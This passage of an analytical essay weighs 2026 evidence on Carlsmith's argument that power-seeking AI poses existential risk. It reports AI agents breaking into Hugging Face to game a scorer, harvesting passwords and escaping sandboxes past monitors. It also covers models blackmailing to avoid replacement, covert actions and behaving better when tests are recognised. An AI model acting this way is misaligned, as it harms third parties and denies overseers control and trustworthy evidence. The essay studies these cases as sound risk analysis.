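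Success rates also vary with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

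METR's November update tried to measure judgment directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can check its answers, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results, which fit his and Narayanan's doubts about how well test scores predict real-world performance.

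Benchmark scores have been a poor guide to practical ability before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks. Today's agents are clearly useful, so the parallel is only partial. But no one has a record of using benchmark scores to predict correctly when practical abilities will arrive, and this link has the least evidence of the three.

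### How close is an APS system?

Carlsmith's definition has three parts, and AI systems in 2026 meet them to different degrees.

Measured trends come closest to Carlsmith's criteria on planning, where he set a low bar. He counted AlphaGo but excluded a program that writes a business plan on request without using it to pursue anything. An agent that launches an experiment, watches it and fixes problems seems to qualify. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a workplace chat application.

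Strategic awareness, as Carlsmith defines it, requires a system to answer, roughly as accurately as a person would, questions such as what would follow if it resisted being shut down, and to use the answers when it plans. Current chatbots can discuss such questions fluently. It is much harder to find out whether agents use this knowledge when they plan, because a good answer in conversation doesn't show it.

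The data bear most directly on advanced capability, but Carlsmith's definition makes them hard to apply. A system needs superhuman performance on only "some set of tasks" that bring real power, but it has to more or less fully automate them. AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, but OpenAI says people remain central to its research. One analyst might count a system that beats every human at finding software flaws, while another might require it to carry out a whole attack, including choosing the target. Carlsmith knowingly accepted this imprecision, so the two analysts could look at the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether his first premise had come true.

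I think 65 percent is now too low for that premise. When Carlsmith made the estimate, the best models could do programming tasks that take a person well under a minute, and he allowed almost half a century for powerful AI to arrive. The remaining doubt is mainly about whether judgment will improve as other skills have, or whether people will stop development before it does. The trend is good evidence that the old figure was too low, but it doesn't determine a new one, since two people could agree on all of METR's measurements while one estimates 80 percent and the other 97 percent.

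### Paying for agents

One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting his second premise was that AI systems in 2021 mostly lacked either planning or strategic awareness, which he thought might be a clue to which types of system would be economically important.

This evidence now points the other way. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents would have cost $2,400 at the prices the company charges customers, up 62 percent from September. That is $600,000 over 250 working days. For the heaviest tenth of users, daily use would have cost at least $23,000. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

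These users work for a company that sells agents, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. A hospital or a law firm might want to use agents far less. Heavy use also isn't the same as value, since some of the agents' work needs redoing. Still, it would be odd for researchers to be willing to trade 40 percent of their colleagues for agents that didn't help them.

The companies also compete to top METR's chart, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips to train stronger models. Anthropic's models kept improving faster in the weeks after its chief executive publicly called for a slower pace, and the company later listed its shares on the stock market with great success.

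All of this is evidence of strong incentives to build capable systems that plan, though new observations could overturn it, for instance if customers stopped paying for agents once the novelty wore off. It is weaker evidence about strategic awareness, because nobody buys a coding agent for its understanding of what it could do with power over people. Carlsmith thought strategic awareness might still develop as a byproduct of training for other tasks. An agent that has to negotiate for computing time or guess what a manager will approve already needs some of it.

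## What evidence bears on whether advanced AI will be misaligned and seek power?

Strong incentives to build capable agents would do little harm if developers could easily make those agents safe. Carlsmith assigns 40 percent to his third premise, that developers can't easily do this, and 65 percent to his fourth, that some deployed systems will seek power in misaligned ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The amount of damage depends partly on how people respond, but whether the systems seek power depends mostly on how training has shaped them.

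There is no trend line for misalignment or power-seeking comparable to METR's time horizons. People debating the risk draw on theories about which goals are useful to almost any agent, experiments on current models, unstaged incidents, and attempts to train away bad behavior.

### The evidence in 2023

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong empirical evidence for only one part of the argument that advanced AI will be misaligned and seek power. That part is specification gaming, in which AI systems do what their designers literally asked for instead of what they meant, and it happens often. OpenAI once rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle the same targets, crashing and catching fire, without finishing. A health-care program in use in 2019 predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for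 how sick they were. Because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients, the program rated them as healthier than white patients even when the Black patients had more chronic illnesses.

Hadshar found less evidence for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. The examples were few, harmless and open to interpretation. She knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking, though she considered the theoretical arguments for it strong. She interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them skeptics, and most called the evidence at least somewhat speculative. One put about 60 percent of the weight on theoretical arguments and 40 percent on examples, but admitted to more or less making up the figures.

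Hadshar concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that misaligned, power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. That was a fair summary in 2023, but it was compatible with a probability of either 15 or 70 percent for Carlsmith's third premise.

### Useful goals and pursued goals

The theoretical case starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Some things, such as survival, resources and freedom of action, help with almost any goal, so many kinds of agent are likely to pursue them. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power often produces results that developers reward, so punishing visible attempts to gain power could teach a system to make discreet ones.

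Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the thesis into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define the power of a situation s as the reward an agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward from acting as well as possible from s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the agent gives later rewards.

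Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down, which is one state it can never leave, and entering a room with three states, any of which it can settle in for good. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A very patient agent cares only about the best state it can settle in. Each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent avoids shutdown three times in four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one option's possible futures include a copy of the other's, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favor the first option as favor the second.

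Thorstad, the philosopher whose total for Carlsmith's chain was 0.00002 percent, accepts the mathematics but rejects what people infer from it (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). He argues that people slide from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it, and then to the claim that agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith's chain needs the last claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

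He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has three, the same reasoning implies that the agent will enter Dreamland about 97 percent of the time, so developers could make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If the reasoning fails because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict whether an agent would accept shutdown.

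Thorstad's most important objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and shuffling those values shows only what it would do if they were different. Using the theorem to forecast behavior requires assuming that training scatters values about as widely as the shuffling does. Developers try hard to prevent such scattering, and the theorem can't establish whether they succeed.

Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He drops Turner's assumptions about rewards and models an agent that makes a series of choices leading to final outcomes. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often fails to predict behavior, because we can't always tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, if one door leads to outcomes A and B and another to C and D, neither gives more power than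 the other. But a door that lets the agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as every other door, whatever the agent's goals are. So the thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which no existing system has.

These arguments make it unsurprising if a badly trained system seeks power. They don't show how likely developers are to produce one, and Thorstad doubts that the old examples of specification gaming help much with that. Many of them involved simple programs with hand-written rewards, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. But the question tested whether the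 model knew the right answer, and a system that knows it might still do something else when it has a job to finish.

### Experiments on current models

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, made seven leading models the administrators of an isolated Linux computer and gave them a total of 2,800 tasks, ten in a row per conversation. The model could complete each task by ordinary means, but also had an opportunity to take more power than it needed. In one task, the model had to create an account that could only read certain files, and a power-seeking model might also give itself unrestricted control of the machine. In some runs, the researchers threatened to terminate a model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the checks, to see whether it would try to preserve itself.

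Other language models judged the results. They flagged too many cases, so the researchers used human reviewers' verdicts to correct the estimated rates. As an invented example, suppose a judge flags 8 percent of all cases, including 95 percent of those that show the behavior and 5 percent of those that don't. The true rate is then about (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 3.3 percent. After correction, the estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. Specification gaming and resistance to changes in goals were more pronounced.

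This is reassuring evidence about ordinary office work, but it can't rule out rare behavior. Even if a model never sought power in 400 independent tasks, its true rate could be as high as 0.75 percent, and a popular model performs millions of tasks. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, but they may do worse on subtler cases.

Anthropic got far higher numbers in June 2025, when it tested 16 models from several companies as an email assistant at an invented firm. The assistant learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. But Anthropic had built the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the assistant to avoid replacement,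 and had put the compromising email where the assistant was bound to see it. In a real inbox, the assistant would find thousands of dull messages, and it would have more than one way to object to a decision. Anthropic said it had seen no such behavior in real use.

Other tests are less realistic but more controlled. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether an agent schemes unprompted and whether it can scheme when given guidance, varying one factor at a time. To keep the tests inexpensive and repeatable, it uses GPT-4o to make up the results whenever an agent uses a tool. The agent's actions therefore have no real effects, and it may behave differently when they do.

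The measured rate ranges from zero to 96 percent depending on the situation. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about the situations that powerful systems will meet once deployed, and nobody has a sample of those. The reference class problem arises again, but here the researcher creates the reference class by writing the scenario.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. Each had to find a hidden answer by exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had intended them to work alone and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 agents found one another through an unauthorized message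 board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents had found the answers but believed the scorer would also check how they got them, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI's scorer checked only the answers, and the break-in gained them nothing. The investigators classified roughly 30 percent of agents as mainly after task solutions or the records of other agents, though they found the two motives hard to separate. OpenAI's account gives more weight to cheating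 by looking up solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

The agents' written reasoning bears on Thorstad's argument that language models understand morality. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some asked themselves whether taking part was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined it. One reasoned that the break-in was out of scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it too. A few refused, and one group dropped a plan to email a stranger for access after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

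Hadshar's statement that there are no public examples of misaligned power-seeking is now out of date. The agents collected passwords and took control of other people's computers because these might be useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Some did this for the group without expecting any benefit to their own task. But the episode doesn't show agents seeking lasting power over people. They tried to deceive the scorer and get around automated security checks, and only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans.

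The break-in also fits awkwardly into Carlsmith's chain, because his fourth premise concerns deployed systems and about 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. So the break-in is good evidence that a leading company's training can produce this behavior, but weaker evidence that the behavior is hard to prevent, because OpenAI had not yet made much use of the safeguards it already had.

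Knowing how the behavior arose would help in judging the difficulty. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. It also reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. The outside investigators could not examine this because it was beyond the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a full inquiry would need much more access, such as permission to run the models and search the training data. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The investigators caught the model making errors and could not rule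 out that it had misled them.

### Training the behavior away

Carlsmith's third premise is a claim about difficulty, so the most direct evidence on it comes from attempts to solve the problem. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported training two models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, before responding. In tests unlike the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell about 30-fold, from 13 to 0.4 percent for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the other.

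In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers (AI agents that do research with little human help) had mitigated all ten of the failures it assigned them. This matters for the third premise because it suggests that safety work could speed up along with AI itself. However, Anthropic had already identified these failures, and a developer can't assign anyone to fix misbehavior it hasn't noticed. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

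Anthropic also rates the overall danger of its models. It judged the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible, and said the same of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April 2026, it described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but probably also its greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. These ratings are based on a lot of testing, but they are still the company's judgments about its own product. Some readers could take "very low" to mean one in 1,000, and others one in a million.

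The record of alignment training is encouraging, within limits. Developers have reduced most of the bad behavior they have targeted, but the research model that attacked Hugging Face shows that they don't always target the right behavior in time.

### How far an observation should move a credence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that an observation should make. Let H be the claim that alignment is hard, in the sense of Carlsmith's third premise, and let E be an observation such as the break-in. Then

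P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

If E has a probability of 0.9 when alignment is hard and 0.6 when it isn't, Carlsmith's 40 percent credence that alignment is hard rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 50 percent. If E has a probability of only 0.3 when alignment isn't hard, the new credence is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or 67 percent. The last column of the table shows Carlsmith's new total if his other five credences stay the same.

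| Probability of E if alignment is hard | Probability of E if it isn't | New credence that alignment is hard | Total for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 40% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% | 6.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 67% | 8.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 11.0% |

The figures in the second column are themselves judgments. One person might choose 0.6 because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its safeguards turned down, so even easily solved problems would show up. Another might choose 0.3 because, if alignment were easy, a leading company's ordinary training would already have produced agents that don't attack strangers. Both know the same facts, and they can't settle their disagreement by counting, because nobody can observe many worlds in which alignment is easy and see how often such break-ins happen.

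How much an observation should change an estimate of misalignment depends only on the ratio between its probability if AI will be misaligned and its probability if AI won't be. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.06 give the same 50 percent as 0.9 and 0.6. One of the investigators wrote, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that she had not expected the attack and regards it as a major warning shot. But an observation can surprise someone without being strong evidence about alignment.

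The same evidence is also easy to count more than once. If three reports of misbehavior were independent, and each were 1.5 times as likely when alignment is hard, together they would raise a 40 percent probability that alignment is hard to 69 percent. If they describe three scenarios run on the same few models, they may provide little more evidence than one report, which would raise the probability only to 50 percent. Because many researchers now look for misbehavior, somebody will probably publish an alarming example whether alignment is hard or easy, so the existence of one should barely change anyone's estimate. How often the behavior occurs and how contrived the situation was are more informative.

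### Tests that the model recognizes

By the same arithmetic, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if a misaligned model can recognize the test and behave well on it. Suppose a safe model always passes, and a misaligned one that doesn't recognize the test is exposed 80 percent of the time. If a misaligned model never recognized the test, a clean result would lower a 40 percent credence that the model is misaligned to 12 percent. If it recognized the test nine times in ten and behaved well whenever it did, it would pass 92 percent of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a clean result would lower the credence only to 38 percent.

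Models sometimes recognize tests and behave differently when they do. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that their anti-deception training made models mention more often that they might be in a test, and that models took fewer covert actions when they thought so. Some of the 30-fold improvement may therefore come from models recognizing tests more often.

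Azarm and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making their computer realistic and reading the models' reasoning for signs of recognition. Reading the reasoning would catch a model that writes down its suspicion, but a model might recognize a test without writing about it.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognized that they were in an evaluation, and their reasoning about how it would score them led to the attack. An agent in a real job, with no scorer to fool, might never have attempted it. An optimist can therefore discount the blackmail results by saying the models were playing a part, and a pessimist can discount the good behavior of the administrators for the same reason.

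### From today's models to stronger ones

Even a natural test of today's models would not settle what later systems will do, and people extrapolate in opposite directions. Hadshar's review cites experiments in which more capable programs with badly specified goals departed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes suddenly. It also cites early evidence that larger language models were more likely to flatter users and to express a desire for power. Thorstad expects improvement, because a system trained on a wide range of situations is less likely to misunderstand its goal in a new one. For example, a program trained only to open chests with keys may end up hoarding keys, but a language model can explain why hoarding keys is not the goal.

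Both may be partly right. Broad training seems to have made systems better at understanding instructions, while longer and harder tasks have given them more chances to find that breaking the rules helps them succeed. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the break-in used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some pursued riskier strategies as they went on. Earlier models would mostly have run out of approaches before trying such strategies, so their low rate of rule-breaking was weak evidence of what these agents would do.

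Tarsney's result suggests a more basic limit on experiments. If the general incentive to seek power predicts behavior best when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, then testing a system without that chance omits the most important condition. Researchers could pretend to offer the chance, but the more extravagant the offer, the more likely a capable model is to recognize that it is fake.

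### What each side said would change its mind

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to its persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute studied which evidence would change the minds of people on both sides. The study was an adversarial collaboration, meaning a joint study by people who disagree. In April and May 2023, 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions that will have answers by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100.

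The debate changed forecasts little. The median skeptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant from 25 to 20 percent. The two sides disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Doubt about the technology doesn't explain it either, since both sides thought there was a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

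One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations would move them. The worried group said they would worry less if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing. Consistency requires this, because a person can't expect to become more worried whatever happens. For example, someone might put the risk at 20 percent, see a 30 percent chance that the abilities will be found, and plan to raise the estimate to 27 percent if they are. That person must then lower it to 17 percent if they aren't, since 0.3 × 27 + 0.7 × 17 = 20.

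The institute estimated that learning the answer to that kind of question would close about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. A small figure is partly to be expected, because if both sides already agreed that one question would settle the dispute, and on its likely answer, they would have little left to disagree about.

Apart from that crux, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, and for the worried group they were about alignment and progress in alignment research. Judging by these 2023 answers, the break-in at Hugging Face should affect the skeptics more than the worried group, and successful alignment training should do the opposite.

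This evidence doesn't require skeptics or worried experts to change their views much. A skeptic can say that the agents were only trying to pass a test and did no lasting damage. A worried expert can say that fixing ten known failures in current models shows little about a system capable of hiding another.

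## What is known about pressure to deploy and about human correction of failures?

A technology that is hard to make safe may still do little harm, because people can choose not to use it. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. People should likewise avoid AI that obviously behaves badly, such as a cleaning robot that might kill the cat. Failures are also expensive for companies. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. Anyone who releases a system that might disempower humanity also endangers themselves and their family.

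The fourth premise, in which deployed systems do a trillion dollars of damage, requires an explanation of why people would deploy them anyway, and the fifth, in which the damage grows into disempowerment, requires an explanation of why people would fail to stop them.

### Reasons to deploy a dangerous system

Developers don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a company expects to earn $5 billion from a release that has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $2 billion, and the release looks profitable. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that holds back may lose the $5 billion to a rival whose system is just as risky.

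Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where emitters bear little of the harm their emissions cause. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because an AI disaster could kill the people who caused it. But one release may add very little to that danger, and people have often risked their lives for glory, military victory or scientific discovery.

The number of developers matters because they will differ in caution. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction. If ten developers each judge whether similar systems are safe, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to release first. Developers who spend less on safety may also advance faster, which would leave the least careful companies with the strongest systems. But he expects responsible developers to have more than their share of money and talent.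 One anonymous reviewer of his report found the comparison with climate change misleading because almost anyone can emit carbon, while few will be able to build an APS system.

The systems would also be extremely useful. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if that got them more food. People would find it hard to refuse their help in a pandemic, and a political candidate who refused it would lose to one who accepted it. People might therefore give the chimpanzees influence even if they knew the chimpanzees would take power given the chance.

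Deception would make these decisions harder. Developers will be watching for it, and the first attempts, by weaker systems, should be clumsy. But developers who can catch those attempts may still be fooled by a system much more capable than they are. A deceptive system would also benefit from convincing its developers that they had solved the problem.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks there is a 35 percent chance that no trillion-dollar failure happens if alignment is hard. Before a failure that large, people would have to respond badly to a good number of smaller ones. The systems might also have limited abilities or short-term goals, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale.

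### Releases and pauses in 2026

Developers' decisions in 2026 are evidence for both sides. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer followed that rule, none would pause in a close race, when competition discourages caution most.

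OpenAI kept releasing models as its own risk ratings for them rose. In February, as a precaution, it treated a model as a "High" cybersecurity risk for the first time. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and began releasing it two days later. As safeguards, it made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers.

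Both companies also stopped work when something went wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

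The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access during training, and resumed on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

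METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so the correction didn't reach users.

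These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop training for safety reasons while its rivals continue. But they were short and followed known incidents, and the company with the problem also decided when it was solved. They don't show what a company would do if a fix took two years. The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up sales without announcing when it would get them back.

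Attempts to slow the whole industry have produced few obligations so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to allowing in the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

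Laws can bind unwilling companies, but they take longer. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay matters less for loss of control than it may seem.

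### Why warnings may not be enough

The 2026 pauses were responses to what Carlsmith calls warning shots. He would welcome such warnings, especially early ones, but doubts they would be enough.

Penalizing a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody detects. Carlsmith cites an example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms reproduced, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it. When he randomized the test conditions, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some always got through.

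Those organisms did not know that anyone was testing them. A system that does know may show fewer warning signs as it becomes more capable, even if its goals are no better. Developers would see misbehavior decline and could easily conclude that they had fixed it.

People can also understand a problem well and still fail to act. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. When Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021, climate change was still getting worse.

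Aschenbrenner (2021), a reviewer invited by Open Philanthropy, has much more faith in correction. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argues that competition already keeps powerful agents with bad goals in check, such as Amazon and China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. A misaligned AI would face the same competition, including from narrow AI systems that defend computer networks and other AI systems that people could order to fight it. It would also need a large share of the world's chips, and a navy can intercept chip shipments or fire missiles at data centers. For misaligned AI to win, many different systems would have to fail in the same way and deceive people together for years, although each would have chances to expose the others.

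In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith says that humanity could lose control without any one system winning. Humans compete with and restrain one another, yet chimpanzees have little say in what happens to them. He imagines a world of powerful systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check, but if people could no longer compete with any of them, the future would be devoted to clicks. He adds that the systems could easily fail in the same way if nobody had worked out how to align them, and that someone who can reliably get a misaligned system to fight on their side has solved much of the alignment problem.

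They also disagree about what happens after a limited failure. Aschenbrenner can imagine a frightening incident that people contain, followed by a moratorium during which narrower systems help solve alignment. Carlsmith thinks few systems would be dangerous enough to cause a worldwide moratorium and still weak enough for people to stop. He also expects that people would never correct some failures. For example, a system that copied itself across the internet and quietly made money might become one of the many problems the world lives with.

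OpenAI's use of agents to find holes in its own defenses is the kind of help Aschenbrenner expected. The break-in at Hugging Face is less encouraging. But it is weak evidence about whether rival systems would conspire, because nearly all the agents that cooperated in it were copies of one model.

### Choosing the past cases

A forecaster could use either China or chimpanzees as a reference class, and that choice largely determines the forecast. The table lists some cases that people use, or could use, to estimate how well humanity corrects its failures.

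| Past case | What happened | How it differs from power-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Accidents led to stricter rules and fewer new plants | A reactor doesn't resist repair |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them; President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Bombs need rare materials that inspectors can track |
| Human cloning | Scientists have mostly refrained from it | It offers little profit or military advantage |
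| Pandemics | Vaccines for COVID arrived within a year, but the virus still circulates | A virus spreads and adapts but doesn't plan |
| Climate change | Emissions rose for decades after the first warnings | The harm is slow, and almost everyone contributes |
| Humans and chimpanzees | Chimpanzees never regained control of their future | Chimpanzees had no part in designing humans |

Industrial accidents are the most reassuring of these comparisons, because they have often led to stricter rules. Carlsmith also notes that countries have built and used fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. But the people who made those corrections could take their time, because they did not face an opponent trying to defeat them. Carlsmith thinks a rapid increase in AI abilities would leave less time to respond.

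Pandemics are a closer comparison, because early mistakes grow. They also show how large a disaster people can survive without losing control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID cost the United States alone $16 trillion, 16 times his damage threshold. Using disasters that cost more than a trillion dollars as the reference class, including the world wars and the 2008 financial crisis, suggests a very low probability for the fifth premise, because none of them permanently disempowered humanity.

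Someone else might choose conflicts in which one side was far more capable than the other, such as the European conquest of the Americas. In those conflicts the weaker side often lost control for good, so the same premise would get a high probability.

A forecaster might give the fifth premise 2 percent if AI is like past disasters and 70 percent if it is like past conquests. If she gives the conquests a weight of 10 percent, her estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 70, or about 9 percent. If she weights the two equally, it is 36 percent. On these invented figures, the superforecasters' 5 percent corresponds to a weight of about 4 percent on the conquests, and Carlsmith's 40 percent to about 56 percent. People who think of AI as a technology tend to compare it with reactors and planes, while people who think of it as a rival compare it with wars and other species. Historical records can't show which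 comparison is right, because forecasters disagree partly about whether AI will behave like a rival.

### Thirty corrected failures

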